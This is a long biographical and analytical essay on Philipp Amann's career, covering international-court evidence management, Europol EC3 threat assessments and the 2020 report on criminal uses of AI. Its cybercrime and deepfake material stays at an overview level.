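# Philipp Amann's career in cybersecurity and at Europol's European Cybercrime Centre

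## Education and work in international organisations before Europol

Philipp Amann is an information security specialist who has spent most of his career in international organisations. He joined Europol's European Cybercrime Centre (EC3) in 2014 and became its head of strategy. He later ran information security for the Austrian Post group, and by February 2026 he headed the digital security division of the European Central Bank, the post listed first in the European Commission's short biography, *Philipp Amann*. In the fifteen years before Europol, he worked for four other bodies: two that deal with weapons, one that prosecutes war crimes, and one that covers security in Europe more generally.

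### Europol, EC3 and digital forensics

Europol, the European Union's law enforcement agency, is based in The Hague and has about 1,700 staff. Much of its work is gathering criminal intelligence and passing it between national police forces, which make the arrests. The EU opened the European Cybercrime Centre (EC3) inside Europol on 11 January 2013, with a staff of 30 and a budget of about 3.6 million euros. The centre coordinates cross-border cybercrime cases and gives police forces technical help, including forensics. ECSO, a European cybersecurity association, lists digital and document forensics for complex cases alongside threat analysis, contact with industry, and prevention in a biography of EC3's head for a 2024 meeting.

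Digital forensics means recovering and examining data from devices and networks so that it can serve as evidence. Much of the difficulty lies in keeping the data usable as evidence. Switching on a suspect's laptop and looking through the files may change the record of when somebody last used them, and a defence lawyer can then ask what else changed. Examiners therefore usually make an exact copy and work on that. They also compute a hash, a short string of characters that a formula derives from the data. Changing one letter in a file changes the hash, so a hash that matches at seizure and at trial is strong evidence that the data stayed the same. Examiners also log everyone who held the item in between, a record lawyers call the chain of custody. The EU has estimated that 85% of criminal investigations involve electronic evidence, so these practices matter well beyond cybercrime.

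### From Vienna to The Hague and back, 1996–2014

The fullest account of Amann's early career is *Dr. Philipp Amann*, a CV from the European Forum Alpbach, a conference in the Austrian Alps. Its latest dated entry is from April 2017. The CV lists a master's degree in computer science and economics from the University of Vienna in 1996. Later biographies call the subject business informatics, a discipline at German-speaking universities that combines computing with business administration. He received a doctorate in business informatics and information management from the same university in 2004. Eventible's *Philipp Amann*, a first-person speaker profile, adds knowledge management to the field of the doctorate. Knowledge management is roughly the study of how an organisation retains what its people know, and it is also a subject of his later research.

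He finished the doctorate while working. From 1999 to 2005 he was an information system specialist at the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization in Vienna. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, and the organisation's main task is to detect them. Its stations around the world register shock waves in the ground, the oceans and the atmosphere, sample the air for radioactive material, and send the results to Vienna. Amann's CV doesn't describe his duties, but his job title suggests that he built or ran information systems and probably did not analyse whether tremors were nuclear explosions.

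In 2005 he moved to The Hague as an information officer in the Office of the Prosecutor at the International Criminal Court (ICC). The court tries genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes, and its cases can involve tens of thousands of victims, according to The Irish Times' *Digital evidence requires an understanding of ‘cyberlaw’*. The Office of the Prosecutor investigates these crimes and brings charges. An information officer there would presumably have managed the material prosecutors use to build cases, or the systems that hold it. This job is the most relevant to his later publications.

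Two years later he became a section head at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), also in The Hague, and stayed until 2009. The OPCW oversees the treaty that bans chemical weapons and checks that states destroy their declared stocks. "Section head" is the first title on his CV that clearly involves managing people, though the CV does not specify which section he ran. *Philipp Amann, Senior Strategic Analyst, Europol*, a March 2015 interview in Forensic Focus, introduces him as a former senior manager at both the OPCW and the ICC, although the titles on his CV support this description better for the OPCW than for the ICC.

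From 2009 to 2014 he was back in Vienna, at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a forum of 57 states that covers issues from arms control to policing. He was an information management officer and the technical focal point for cybercrime, meaning the person others contact on the subject. None of his earlier titles had mentioned crime.

An OSCE vacancy notice for a police affairs officer advising on cybercrime, a different post from Amann's, gives some idea of what a focal-point role can involve. The officer designs projects against cybercrime, contributes to analytical papers, helps organise expert meetings, liaises with Europol, Interpol and the Council of Europe, and acts as the department's focal point on cybercrime threats. Amann held his focal-point role alongside an information management job, so his share of such work may well have been smaller and more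 technical.

OSCE's *Cybercrime*, an outline of its current programme, describes the organisation's work as strengthening member states' capacity to investigate and prosecute cybercrime. The OSCE does not run cases itself. The subject was already prominent there in Amann's time. In September 2012, the OSCE devoted its annual two-day meeting of police experts to cybercrime, with sessions on prevention, information exchange, investigator training and cooperation (OSCE, 2012).

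Also in 2012 he began a master's degree in forensic computing and cybercrime investigation at University College Dublin, which he finished in 2014. He could combine it with a job in Vienna because students study remotely while working full time. According to The Irish Times' *Degree of foresight as police forces learn to tackle cybercrime*, the idea for the course came from Detective Inspector Paul Gillen, head of the Irish police's computer crime unit, after 14 years of effort. The newspaper reported on a class of 28 police officers from 16 countries and described the degree as probably the first of its kind in the world for law enforcement.

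University College Dublin's *Commissioner of An Garda Síochána visits the School of Computer Science* (2019) reports that the programme had produced 800 graduates from 70 countries between its start in 2006 and the end of 2019. Its students have included staff of the OSCE and the OPCW, so Amann's presence among the police officers was not unusual. The curriculum is practical. According to the university's *Congratulations to the Class of 2021*, students learn to examine computers and phones, save the contents of a machine's working memory before they vanish, investigate break-ins that used malicious software, trace illicit money and write their own analysis tools. Amann's Vienna degrees had covered how to organise information, and the Dublin degree taught him how to extract it from devices in a form that a court will accept.

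### The 2012 paper on electronic evidence

Before he finished in Dublin, Amann co-wrote *Challenges to Advanced Electronic Evidence Lifecycle Management in an International Court Environment* (Amann, Dillon and Quirchmayr, 2012), about the problems the ICC faced in managing electronic evidence. The paper appeared in *Advances in Information Technology* (2012), the proceedings of a conference in Bangkok that December, for which the editors chose 18 of 37 submissions. Amann had left the court five years earlier. His co-author Mark Dillon wrote about the subject again in 2014, this time explicitly as an insider.

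By 2012 the International Criminal Court (ICC) was already running its daily proceedings on an electronic system, the "e-Court". The ICC's *Unified Technical protocol* (2011), which the court filed in one of its Kenyan cases, covers how evidence and information about witnesses and victims should be provided electronically. It makes the Registry, the court's administration, responsible for the system and requires it to take account of the need for authenticity, accuracy, confidentiality and preservation of the record.

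The evidence might be a video on such a phone. The Council of Europe's *Common types of electronic evidence*, guidance for war-crimes cases, puts preservation first in the lifecycle, which means protecting the data from alteration, damage or loss. Delay is dangerous because the owner may delete the video or lose the phone, and the ICC, which has no police force, often has to wait for a state to act. The next stage is authorisation, the legal permission to access and process the data. If the video is on a cloud server, it may be unclear which country can grant that permission.

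Investigators then collect the data and record what they did, including who copied each file and when. Without that record, nobody can reliably reconstruct the chain of custody years later. Collection can also fail because the prosecutor never gets the material. The Irish Times reported that access to mobile phone records and bank statements was still a key problem for the prosecution when the case against the Kenyan president, Uhuru Kenyatta, collapsed in December 2014.

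The next stage is examination and analysis, the search for facts and connections in the collected material. The 2023 article *Digital evidence and fair trial rights at the International Criminal Court* notes that this work often requires special software and expertise that international tribunals usually lack. It also describes standard rules for collecting, preserving and assessing digital evidence as still at an early stage of development. At the ICC, the prosecutor must then disclose relevant material to the defence and finally present it to the judges. Weaknesses from any earlier stage can surface at this point, because the defence has good reason to look for them.

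Amann and colleagues dealt with two groups of problems. The legal ones concerned the chain of custody in an e-Court and the handling of original evidence. When a court works from electronic files, the original phone, hard drive or sheet of paper still exists, and the court may have to show that the file on the judges' screens corresponds to it. This is hard if the original has degraded or changed hands without a record.

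The paper's other group was organisational. It covered how time-limited mandates, high staff turnover and the length of international trials could affect a court's collection of evidence. Time-limited mandates matter more for temporary tribunals, which must eventually hand over their archives, than for the ICC, which is permanent. High turnover and long trials make each other worse. Thomas Lubanga, the ICC's first defendant, arrived in The Hague in March 2006 and heard the verdict in March 2012. A staff member who catalogued evidence against him at the start and stayed for two years, as Amann did, would have left before the trial opened, along with anything they knew about the evidence but had not written down.

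They proposed managing electronic evidence across the whole organisation and throughout its lifecycle, so that no office would treat its own stage as the entire job. They ended by classifying the core requirements for doing this, as a basis for more detailed modelling. A court could use the classification to see what a good system would have to do, but not whether anyone could build one or what it would cost.

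The diagnosis, at least, has held up fairly well. In *Electronic Courts and the Challenges in Managing Evidence*, Dillon and Beresford (2014) again named high staff turnover as a problem, because courts lose knowledge when staff leave. They added the large amount of metadata (data about data, such as the time and place of a photograph) that mobile devices generate. Dillon had also co-written the 2012 paper, so this is not really independent support. *The 2013 Salzburg Workshop on Cyber Investigations* (Ashouri, Bowers and Warden, 2014) is a better check, because none of its authors worked on the 2012 paper and its overview of digital evidence in international criminal courts also covered the chain of custody and preservation.

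The ICC has since bought or built a good deal of technology. In May 2023 its prosecutor opened OTPLink, an online portal for submitting evidence, which had received 74,803 submissions with more than 400,000 files by October 2024. Contrario ICL's *Toward Cybersecurity Standards for Digital Evidence at the ICC* (2026) gives these figures and calls the court's systems a real achievement, but argues that they organize evidence without authenticating it. The e-Court protocol's metadata fields serve document management and leave out hashes, logs of how investigators acquired the data, and custody chains. If that is right, part of the legal problem that Amann and his co-authors described in 2012 was still unsolved in 2026.

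The 2012 paper's general remedy has since become ordinary advice. The National Center for State Courts in the United States (NCSC, 2026) recommends that courts adopt a unified approach to digital evidence throughout its lifecycle, with defined roles, audit logs and a roadmap for courts at different stages. There is no sign that the paper influenced this guidance, and courts with more and more digital files could easily arrive at the idea on their own.

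### Two awards and an unnamed employer

The first of two awards listed on Amann's CV is a "Certificate of Recognition, Nobel Peace Prize", dated 2013 and associated with the OPCW. The Norwegian Nobel Committee gave that year's Peace Prize to the OPCW as an organisation, for its efforts to eliminate chemical weapons, so Amann is not a Nobel laureate. He had left the OPCW four years before the prize, and the certificate most likely acknowledges his time on its staff.

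The second is the Irish Police Commissioner's Medal, from 2014, which is almost certainly a student prize from his Dublin degree rather than a decoration for police work. The commissioner of the Irish police gives a medal to the best students on the forensic computing course, and in 2021 University College Dublin chose the winner by average grade and the quality of the dissertation. Winners need not be police officers. The joint winners in 2019 were a network engineer in the Irish Defence Forces and an analyst at the US tax authority. The date of Amann's medal is consistent with this explanation, as is his statement on Eventible that he graduated at the top of his class.

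Several later biographies of Amann, including RSA Conference's *Philipp Amann* and IDSF's *Speaker Profile*, list the financial sector among the fields he has worked in, but his CV lists no financial employer. The phrase can't refer to the European Central Bank, because it already appears in Swiss Cyber Storm's *Philipp Amann*, a biography for a 2021 event, when he was still at EC3. The financial work may date from the three years between his master's degree and his first listed job, for which the CV has no entry, but none of the biographies gives a date or an employer for it. The phrase may also mean only that he worked with financial firms, since on Eventible he mentions experience in "collaborating with the financial sector".

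## Threat assessment and partnerships at the European Cybercrime Centre

Amann joined EC3 in 2014, and documents from the time show that he became head of strategy about two years later. In *Strategic and operational threat analysis at Europol's EC3*, the slides of a February 2015 talk at the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, he introduced himself as a senior strategic analyst and leader of the Strategy and Development team (Amann, 2015). Forensic Focus used the analyst title a month later, and *Adaptive Defense* (Świątkowska, Palmer and Amann, 2016), a paper on how organisations can plan their security, lists him in much the same two roles. The December 2016 issue of Europol's *EC3 Bulletin* reports his promotion, welcoming him as the successor to Olivier Burgersdijk, who had helped set up the centre and was moving to another job at Europol. Amann's CV from European Forum Alpbach lists only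 one EC3 title, head of strategy since 2014, probably because it merges the two posts.

It is less clear when he left. Swiss Cyber Storm still listed him as head of strategy in 2021. Nordea's *Cybersecurity II*, a report for the Nordic bank's corporate clients, calls him the former head, and its companion podcast, *Cybercrime is a serious business risk, not an IT problem*, came out on 23 May 2023. He therefore headed strategy for at most six and a half years.

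According to the author note to *Changing the rules of the game*, an article Amann wrote with Klayn and their colleague Grégory Mounier, he managed the staff who produced EC3's strategic, situational and tactical reports. He also oversaw prevention campaigns, training and relations with outside partners. IDSF adds that he assessed new technology, gave strategic support to investigations, and served on advisory groups and task forces, for instance with the World Economic Forum and ENISA. Metaverse Safety Week gives him the longer title of head of strategy, expertise and stakeholder management, which fits these duties better.

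### How EC3 makes its threat assessment

The unit's best-known product is its annual report on cybercrime, which EC3 first issued as Europol's *2014 Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (iOCTA)*. Amann explained what analysts do with the raw material in his 2015 talk, which he followed in April with an article on intelligence at EC3 for *Cyber Security Review*. He distinguished data, which have no context, from information, which does. Intelligence is information that somebody has evaluated and can act on, and evidence is information or intelligence that a court can use. For example, an IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet, is data when it sits in a log file. It becomes information if police know that it belonged to a server controlling infected computers, and intelligence once an analyst has checked that claim and tied the server to open cases. Prosecutors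 would still need a documented chain of custody before showing it to a judge.

For Europol's *The Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) 2015* (2015), EC3's strategic analysts first used structured surveys, interviews and moderated workshops to gather what national cybercrime units and Europol's own investigators were seeing. The Europol teams cover cyber attacks, payment fraud and child sexual exploitation online. The analysts then added open-source research and contributions from companies and academics to support or contrast with the police view. Three professors, Marco Gercke, Michael Levi and Alan Woodward, sat on an advisory board. Each chapter describes a threat, predicts how it will develop and ends with recommendations, mostly for police.

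The assessment is meant for decision-makers, from policy officials to people who plan operations. The most practical part for them is a list of proposed priorities for EMPACT, the platform through which EU states and agencies organise joint action against serious crime. The 2015 edition's proposals for 2016 included taking down botnets (networks of hijacked computers), acting against the sale of ransomware, and identifying and rescuing abused children. Europol's *Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) 2016* (2016) made similar proposals for 2017 and added paid services that knock websites offline as a target. The lists are only proposals, and they overlap so much from year to year that it is hard to tell how much a new edition changed anyone's plans.

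Europol acknowledged that the method has a built-in limit. In 2014 it wrote that reliable figures on cybercrime were lacking, even as it reported considerable increases. In 2015 almost two-thirds of member states were investigating ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files or device until the victim pays. A large share of reported cases involved fake police notices demanding a fine, but Europol cautioned that victims may find these easier to recognise and describe. In the 2016 edition, Europol reported that police mostly encountered the malware that does the final damage, while security companies saw more of the software that delivers it, and concluded that police see only a small part of the picture.

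So the IOCTA is best read as an account of what European police are investigating, supplemented in part by industry. The agency that assesses the threat also has a conflict of interest when it asks for money to fight it, as EC3 did in the 2016 edition. Still, the reports are less alarmist than this might suggest. Europol argued in 2015 that most attacks reuse well-known weaknesses and that criminals innovate less than many people believe.

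Amann listed several obstacles inside EC3: limits on sharing with private companies, rules on how long Europol may keep data, too much material, and too few staff with the right languages. He also named the difficulty of getting management support for strategic analysis, and the risk that strategists and operational analysts would run separate intelligence cycles.

It is unclear how much of the early IOCTAs Amann wrote himself. The 2015 edition thanks the three professors by name but credits the drafting to an unnamed team of analysts. He was a senior analyst then, and in the Forensic Focus interview he called the 2014 edition "our" report, so he very likely contributed. Later, as head, he was responsible for delivering the IOCTA.

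### The 2015 study of forensic laboratories

The research published under Amann's name in these years returned to the concerns of his 2012 paper on the International Criminal Court. In *Designing Robustness and Resilience in Digital Investigation Laboratories*, Amann and James (2015) examined what lets a police forensics unit keep working properly while technology, crime and its own staff change. Amann presented the study with Joshua James, who worked at a research laboratory for digital forensic investigation, at the European meeting of the Digital Forensics Research Workshop in Dublin in March 2015.

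They sent a structured questionnaire to 72 law enforcement agencies and subject experts and received about 21 replies (about 29%), some of them oral. From these they drew seven elements of a resilient laboratory: a digital forensics strategy, forensic discipline, standardisation, continuous education and training, research and development, cooperation, and human resources. In the interview, Amann said a resilient laboratory should cope with surprises and also watch for and correct drift from its normal standards, which makes quality management and knowledge management part of its work.

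One finding was that half of police forensic examiners left within their first five years. The questionnaire did not include a question about why they left, but Amann inferred from other answers that heavy workloads, small training budgets and better pay in the private sector were to blame. He also noted that many examiners preferred police work for its job security and the chance to go after criminals.

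Twenty-one replies are too few for a precise estimate. Even in a random sample of that size, a 50% result on a yes-or-no question would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points either way. This sample was not random because recipients chose whether to answer, and laboratories struggling with turnover may have been more likely to reply, or less likely because they were too busy. Combining agencies with individual experts makes the figure even harder to interpret. These problems affect the list of seven elements less, because a small group of practitioners can identify what matters without measuring how common it is.

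Surveys in this field are usually small. *DFPulse* (Hargreaves, Breitinger and colleagues, 2024) was the largest survey of digital forensic practitioners at the time, with 122 respondents. *Forensic Focus International Well-Being Study 2026 Report* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) found that 28% of 179 investigators thought they were likely to leave their role within 12 months. Losing half of a workforce over five years works out at about 13% a year, so the newer figure looks worse. But people who expect to leave often stay, and some who leave a role take another in the same organisation. The 2026 survey suggests that retention is a lasting problem, but it doesn't confirm Amann's number.

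### Crime-as-a-service

Crime-as-a-service is the sale or rental of criminal tools and skills. A buyer can rent a botnet, order an attack that floods a website with traffic, or pay somebody to write malware or crack passwords. Blackshades, an example from the 2015 IOCTA, cost about 35 euros on hacking forums and let someone with no programming skill do serious harm. It gave its user remote control of other people's computers, could encrypt files for ransom, and came with a marketplace for trading access to infected machines.

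Amann's view of cybercrime centres on an imbalance between attackers and the organisations they attack. Świątkowska and colleagues argued that the market gives attackers abilities out of proportion to their skills, while the organisations bear the risks and costs. Amann said much the same years later when Viktor Sonebäck interviewed him for the Nordea report, and parts of his answer match the 2015 IOCTA almost word for word. Either he helped write the original passage or he had picked up Europol's usual wording. He added that ransomware groups now specialise in single steps of an attack and rent out the result. In *Europol's Philipp Amann on Building Better Methods of Information Sharing*, a Future of Cyber Risk podcast recorded while he was still head, the examples also include rogue cryptocurrency exchanges and criminal VPN services, which hide a user's location.

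Amann told Sonebäck it was safe to assume that organised and other profit-driven criminals were responsible for most cybercrime, both by volume and by financial damage. He cautioned that victims underreport, definitions differ and state-backed hackers try to stay hidden. He also said that some groups work both for states and for profit.

If many criminals depend on a few suppliers, police can disrupt more crime by targeting the suppliers. Amann and Klayn based their article on this kind of reasoning. They argued that coordinated action against the key threats, backed by adequate laws, can raise the risk criminals face, and that prevention and disruption can put criminals at a further disadvantage. The suppliers on the 2015 IOCTA's target list include "bulletproof" hosting companies, which keep criminal servers online, and services that test whether antivirus programs would catch new malware.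 The list also includes money mules, who pass stolen funds through their own accounts.

The results up to 2016 were mixed. In May 2014 an operation that EC3 helped coordinate led to almost 100 arrests in 16 countries over the Blackshades program. A year later the program was still available, though fewer criminals used it. Also in May 2014, police and companies disrupted the botnet that spread CryptoLocker, a ransomware program that had reportedly infected more than 250,000 computers and brought in over 24 million euros in its first two months. By 2016 ransomware programs had multiplied. Europol observed that every police success gives criminals a reason to innovate. These operations clearly hurt particular groups, but there is much less evidence that they made a lasting change to the overall risks of cybercrime.

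### Advisory Groups, J-CAT and No More Ransom

EC3 cannot make companies or foreign police forces cooperate, so much of its work consists of keeping them in regular contact. Its Advisory Groups do this for industry. There were two when Amann spoke at ENISA in February 2015 and three by the time of the Nordea interview, for internet security companies, the financial sector and communication providers, with around 70 senior experts in total. Members contribute to the IOCTA and work with EC3 on particular threats. They are probably most useful because they see attacks that are not reported to the police.

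The strategy unit's tasks included managing the groups, according to Swiss Cyber Storm. Amann and Mounier both dealt with industry. Since 2015, Mounier had led a separate outreach team responsible for EC3's strategic engagement with the private sector.

Getting organisations to share information is difficult. A bank may fear publicity if it reports a breach, and a police force may not be allowed to tell the bank what it knows. In the podcast, Amann discussed trust, resources, common ground and incentives as conditions for lasting cooperation. EC3 was already trying some technical fixes in 2015. Amann listed a common vocabulary for exchanges between police and computer emergency response teams, and "anonymized cross-matching", which would presumably let two organisations check whether they hold the same item, such as a suspect's email address, without revealing the rest of their data.

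The Joint Cybercrime Action Taskforce (J-CAT), which started in 2014, brings cybercrime specialists from EU and non-EU police forces together at EC3, where they work on shared cases and with partners such as Interpol and the FBI. If a gang operates from one country, rents servers in a second and robs people in a third, the officers concerned can plan the case together and avoid duplicating each other's work. Europol cited Operation Avalanche, which ended in late 2016, as an example of the investigation and coordination that J-CAT and two other EC3 teams provided.

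By Europol's count, EC3 supported 72 successful high-level operations in 2014 and 131 in 2015. These figures cover the whole centre and do not isolate J-CAT's part. An operation that arrests one seller also counts the same as one that dismantles a botnet. Aglika Klayn, Amann's co-author, coordinated J-CAT when their article appeared. Amann's unit provided strategic support, such as identifying which criminal services were worth targeting.

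Police and security companies launched the No More Ransom website in 2016 to explain ransomware and help victims recover their files without paying. Recovery is possible when somebody has the decryption key or finds a flaw in the criminals' encryption. In May 2016, for example, the developers of the ransomware Teslacrypt stopped work on it, apologised and published their master key, which allowed all its victims to recover their files. Without a key or a flaw, the site can offer little beyond advice. Some biographies list No More Ransom among the campaigns Amann managed, but it launched before his promotion, so they are evidence that he later helped run it, not that he founded it.

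In the Nordea interview, he likewise advised companies to build a network of partners, including the police, before an attack. When Sonebäck pressed him for one measure to start with, he chose strong multi-factor authentication, which requires something beyond a password to log in. In 2016, Świątkowska and colleagues had described a group of fraudsters who tricked executives, researchers and lawyers at pharmaceutical and biomedical companies into giving up their email passwords, then read their messages for news that would move share prices. The attackers needed no malware, and the victims' systems did not require a second proof of identity.

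### Cross-border evidence and police access

In the Forensic Focus interview, Amann blamed inadequate laws and a lack of common standards for the slow exchange of evidence between countries. Countries usually request evidence through a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which one state's authorities formally ask another's for help. Europol had complained about the limits of this process in 2014 and pointed out that many countries outside the EU had no adequate legal framework for it. Even with good cooperation, Amann said, police often cannot tell who is behind a nickname or an IP address, or where a server is.

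His remedies were mostly practical: more trust between the parties, coordinated training, and shared testing of forensic software so that its results stand up in court. He also expected agencies to divide the work, with not every agency mastering every technique, and called this "Tackling Cybercrime as a Service". The 2016 IOCTA proposes something very similar, that police and their partners specialise and offer their skills to one another. This would help a small force that has a phone it can't unlock, but would do little for one whose evidence is on a server in a country that doesn't answer requests.

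He strongly believed that a balance was possible between protecting citizens' data and investigating people who abuse encryption and anonymity services, and he wanted an open discussion that included the public to find it. He also said that people must know what special powers the police have, when they may use them, and what controls keep that use proportionate, and that "there is work to do" if any of this is unclear.

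Many cryptographers would object that public debate cannot settle the hardest problem, which is that encryption police can open on demand needs a spare key or a deliberate weakness that a criminal or a hostile state may also find. Clear rules and honest officers do not remove that risk. Amann did not call for such a weakness in the interview, and his point about legitimacy holds for any police power. But he did not explain what a balance would look like for a message that only the sender and the recipient can read.

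EC3's reports from the time have the same gap. In 2015 Europol asked legislators, industry and academics to agree on a "workable solution" to encryption, but conceded that the debate still needed a quantitative analysis of how much encryption hindered investigations. More concretely, it suggested examining devices on the spot while they are running, when the data may still be readable. In 2016 Europol repeated this advice and added that police should avoid weakening cybersecurity in general, thereby accepting a good part of the cryptographers' case. Examining a running device doesn't require weakened encryption, but police have to reach the device in time.

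The discussion Amann asked for has continued since. Europol's *The Cyber Blue Line* (2021) again proposed a dialogue among all the parties about responsibility and safety online, with Europol providing the platform. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), the latest IOCTA, still lists encryption in its subtitle among the things expanding cybercrime.

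## Criminal use of AI enters his work

By 2019 Europol was treating AI as a technology that could change both crime and policing. On 18 July it published *Do Criminals Dream of Electric Sheep?*, a survey of new technologies. Its subjects included AI, quantum computing, 5G, cryptocurrencies, 3D printing and genetics, according to Riehle (2019) in *Europol Report on Disruptive Technologies and Future Crime*. Europol concluded that these technologies offered police opportunities as great as the challenges. AI could help secure devices but also give hackers new ways to attack them, according to MacSurfer's *AI, quantum computing and 5G could make criminals more dangerous than ever*. It is unclear whether Amann worked on this survey, but sixteen months later he was credited on a much more detailed report on AI alone.

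AI was prominent in the IOCTA by July 2024, when Quick News Africa reported that year's findings under the headline *Europol warns of increased AI-assisted cybercrime*. Biometric Update headlined its report on the 2025 edition *Europol IOCTA cybercrime report reveals growing use of AI models*. In the 2026 edition, Europol gave automation and AI their own section among the things that make cybercrime easier.

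### The 2020 report and its method

Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol published *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence* on 19 November 2020. Trend Micro is a cybersecurity company, and UNICRI is the United Nations institute for research on crime and justice. Three of the report's seven authors were from Trend Micro, two were from UNICRI, and two, Amann and Aglika Klayn, were from EC3. Amann was the only author who was also one of its three managers. No passage can be attributed to him alone. The technical tests relied partly on Trend Micro's own databases, so the company's researchers very likely ran them. The press release, UNICRI (2020), quotes the head of EC3 and one person from each partner organisation, but not Amann.

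The project started from the question of whether anyone had seen criminals abuse AI. In March 2020 the three organisations held a workshop with J-CAT investigators, industry experts from EC3's Advisory Groups, and the International Criminal Court, Amann's former employer. The authors combined what they heard there with a review of published research, searches for AI in malware, and a study of discussions on criminal forums.

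They distinguished malicious use of AI from malicious abuse. Use means that criminals employ AI to further their own attacks, for instance to improve malware. Abuse means that they attack or trick somebody else's AI system, such as a smart speaker in a victim's home. The distinction is helpful because different people can respond to each. The maker of a smart speaker can fix the speaker but can do nothing about a gang that trains its own software. The authors did not apply the distinction consistently, though. They discussed malware that calls on commercial AI services under abuse, although by their definition a criminal who rents image recognition to pick out victims is using AI.

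They also separated present threats, for which there were documented cases or research, from future ones, for which there was no evidence yet. The label "present" is too strong for many of the examples, which were demonstrations by security researchers. IBM researchers had built a program that hides the identity of its intended target inside a neural network, so an analyst can't find it by reading the code. Another team had trained a system on leaked passwords, and it matched 51% to 73% more passwords than a standard guessing tool alone. Both show what a capable criminal could do, but at one point the authors treated such studies as proof that criminals were already taking steps towards AI, which doesn't follow. They were more careful in their conclusion, where they described the attacks as mostly theoretical.

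### Two searches for AI in malware

The most useful part of the report is probably a pair of tests that found nothing. For the first, the researchers wrote detection rules for TensorFlow (with its companion Keras), PyTorch and RapidMiner, three popular sets of tools for building machine-learning systems. The rules looked for text, such as a copyright notice, that programs built with these tools tend to contain. The researchers ran the rules on VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files with many antivirus engines, and counted a file only if at least two engines had flagged it as malicious. Their first attempts produced a few false alarms, but after refining the rules they found no malware.

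The second test covered malware that sends its data to an AI service over the internet. The researchers listed the AI services of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Yandex and others, and worked out what a connection to each would look like. They then searched two Trend Micro datasets for such connections. One covered the behaviour of malware the company had analysed, and the other covered malicious programs' connections detected by its antivirus software. Again they found none. They suggested that cloud services may cost criminals too much at scale or make them easier to identify.

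The report gives neither the number of files checked nor the proportion of AI-based files the rules could recognise, so readers can't use this null result to calculate an upper limit on how common such files were. If the researchers had checked a million randomly chosen malicious files with rules that recognised every AI-based one, finding none would mean, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about three files in a million were AI-based. (With no hits in *n* cases, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*.) If the rules recognised only one AI-based file in ten, the limit would rise to about thirty in a million.

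The first test could only find malware that antivirus engines had already flagged, so it would miss any that escaped them. One of the main fears about AI is that it will help malware do this. A criminal could also remove the telltale text or use less common tools. Neither test could detect criminals' use of AI before an attack, for example to write a convincing email, because this leaves no trace in the malware.

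The tests are decent evidence that criminals in 2020 were not routinely including standard machine-learning tools in their malware, and weak evidence about anything else. The paper acknowledged that it could not prove such malware did not exist. It also described it as plausible that malware developers were already using AI unnoticed. That may have been true, but the tests do not make it more likely.

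### What criminals discussed on forums

Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol found more material on the forums, although the number of discussions was not yet significant. Much of what sellers offered was for petty fraud. One seller advertised bots that raise the play counts of selected Spotify tracks by imitating listeners with particular tastes. A program that solved the picture puzzles websites use to keep bots out rented for 4,000 rubles (about $54) a week. Other posts discussed bots for trading cryptocurrency and cheating in video games, where professional tournaments offer large prizes.

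Among the more worrying posts, the researchers found tools for locating a person's social media accounts from a photograph and for cloning a voice from a five-second recording. They also found a user asking for help with an automated hacking tool, which suggests interest more than ability.

An advertisement is better evidence of criminal interest than a laboratory demonstration, but it does not prove that the product works or that anyone has bought it. Sellers also have a reason to describe ordinary automation as AI. In the press release, Martin Roesler of Trend Micro said more confidently that AI was already in use for password guessing, puzzle-solving and voice cloning. The evidence for puzzle-solving is fairly good, since people were renting out the software. The best evidence for voice cloning comes from the report's study of deepfakes.

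### Deepfakes

Deepfakes are audio, images or video made or altered with AI to imitate a real person or event. In one common face-swapping method, a program learns to reduce pictures of two people to a shared set of features, such as the position of the eyes and mouth, and to redraw each person from those features. It can then take the features from a picture of the first person and redraw them as the second, who appears with the first person's expression. For a video, the program repeats this for every frame.

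The authors were surprised by how few criminal cases they could find. In September 2019 the company Deeptrace had counted 15,000 deepfake videos online, of which 96% were pornographic. In the clearest case of fraud, in March 2019, a caller used a cloned voice to persuade the head of a British energy firm to send nearly £200,000 to a Hungarian bank account. The security company Symantec knew of three successful attacks of this kind, including that one. In a cruder scheme involving Europol, criminals used clips from a real interview with the agency's former executive director to try to extort 10,000 euros from a victim, who then phoned Europol to ask for the money back.

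The report offers three possible reasons for the low numbers: people usually expose a fake quickly, a convincing one takes skill to make, and older methods of fraud are cheaper and work well. The authors expected convincing fakes to take less skill as the tools improved.

Their discussion of courts is close to Amann's earlier research on electronic evidence. In a British custody dispute, somebody submitted a fake recording in which the father appeared to threaten another person. A matching hash would show that such a file had not changed since the court received it, but not that the father had spoken the words. An equally serious problem is that people can dismiss genuine recordings as fake. In late 2018 a video of Gabon's president, whom nobody had seen in public for months, was probably real but led to rumours of a deepfake and then to a failed coup.

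People who made deepfakes and people who tried to detect them were already learning from each other. In 2018 American researchers noticed that deepfake faces did not blink normally, and soon after they published this, better fakes appeared that did. The paper therefore recommended combining several detection methods. For a suspicious phone call, it suggested hanging up and calling the person back.

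### The recommendations

The general recommendations are broad. The authors wanted police and the security industry to use AI against crime, keep assessing the threat, and work with companies and researchers. They wanted developers to build security and privacy into AI systems from the start. They also favoured rules that are not tied to one technology, because these would need revising less often. In *Report on Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*, Riehle (2021) put using AI to fight crime first in her summary. These recommendations are sensible but include no deadlines or cost estimates, so it would be hard to tell later whether anyone had followed them.

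The policy advice is more contentious. The authors wanted less "politically loaded rhetoric" about AI in cybersecurity because they thought it could hold back police and industry. They accepted that police use of AI can affect individual rights, and asked for ethical guidelines, effective oversight and informed public debate, much as Amann had asked for an open discussion of encryption in 2015. But they said the purpose of the debate was to generate public consent, and a civil liberties group might object that a real debate must allow the public to refuse.

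### His remarks to Nordea and the ChatGPT report

After leaving EC3, Amann discussed AI again in his Nordea interview with Sonebäck. He linked the arrival of AI-as-a-service (AI offered ready to use over the internet) to more automated attacks and growing use of deepfakes and disinformation. He went further than the 2020 report, which had described few criminal deepfakes, but gave no figures. He also said that ChatGPT and similar language models created new risks, such as the automated development of malware.

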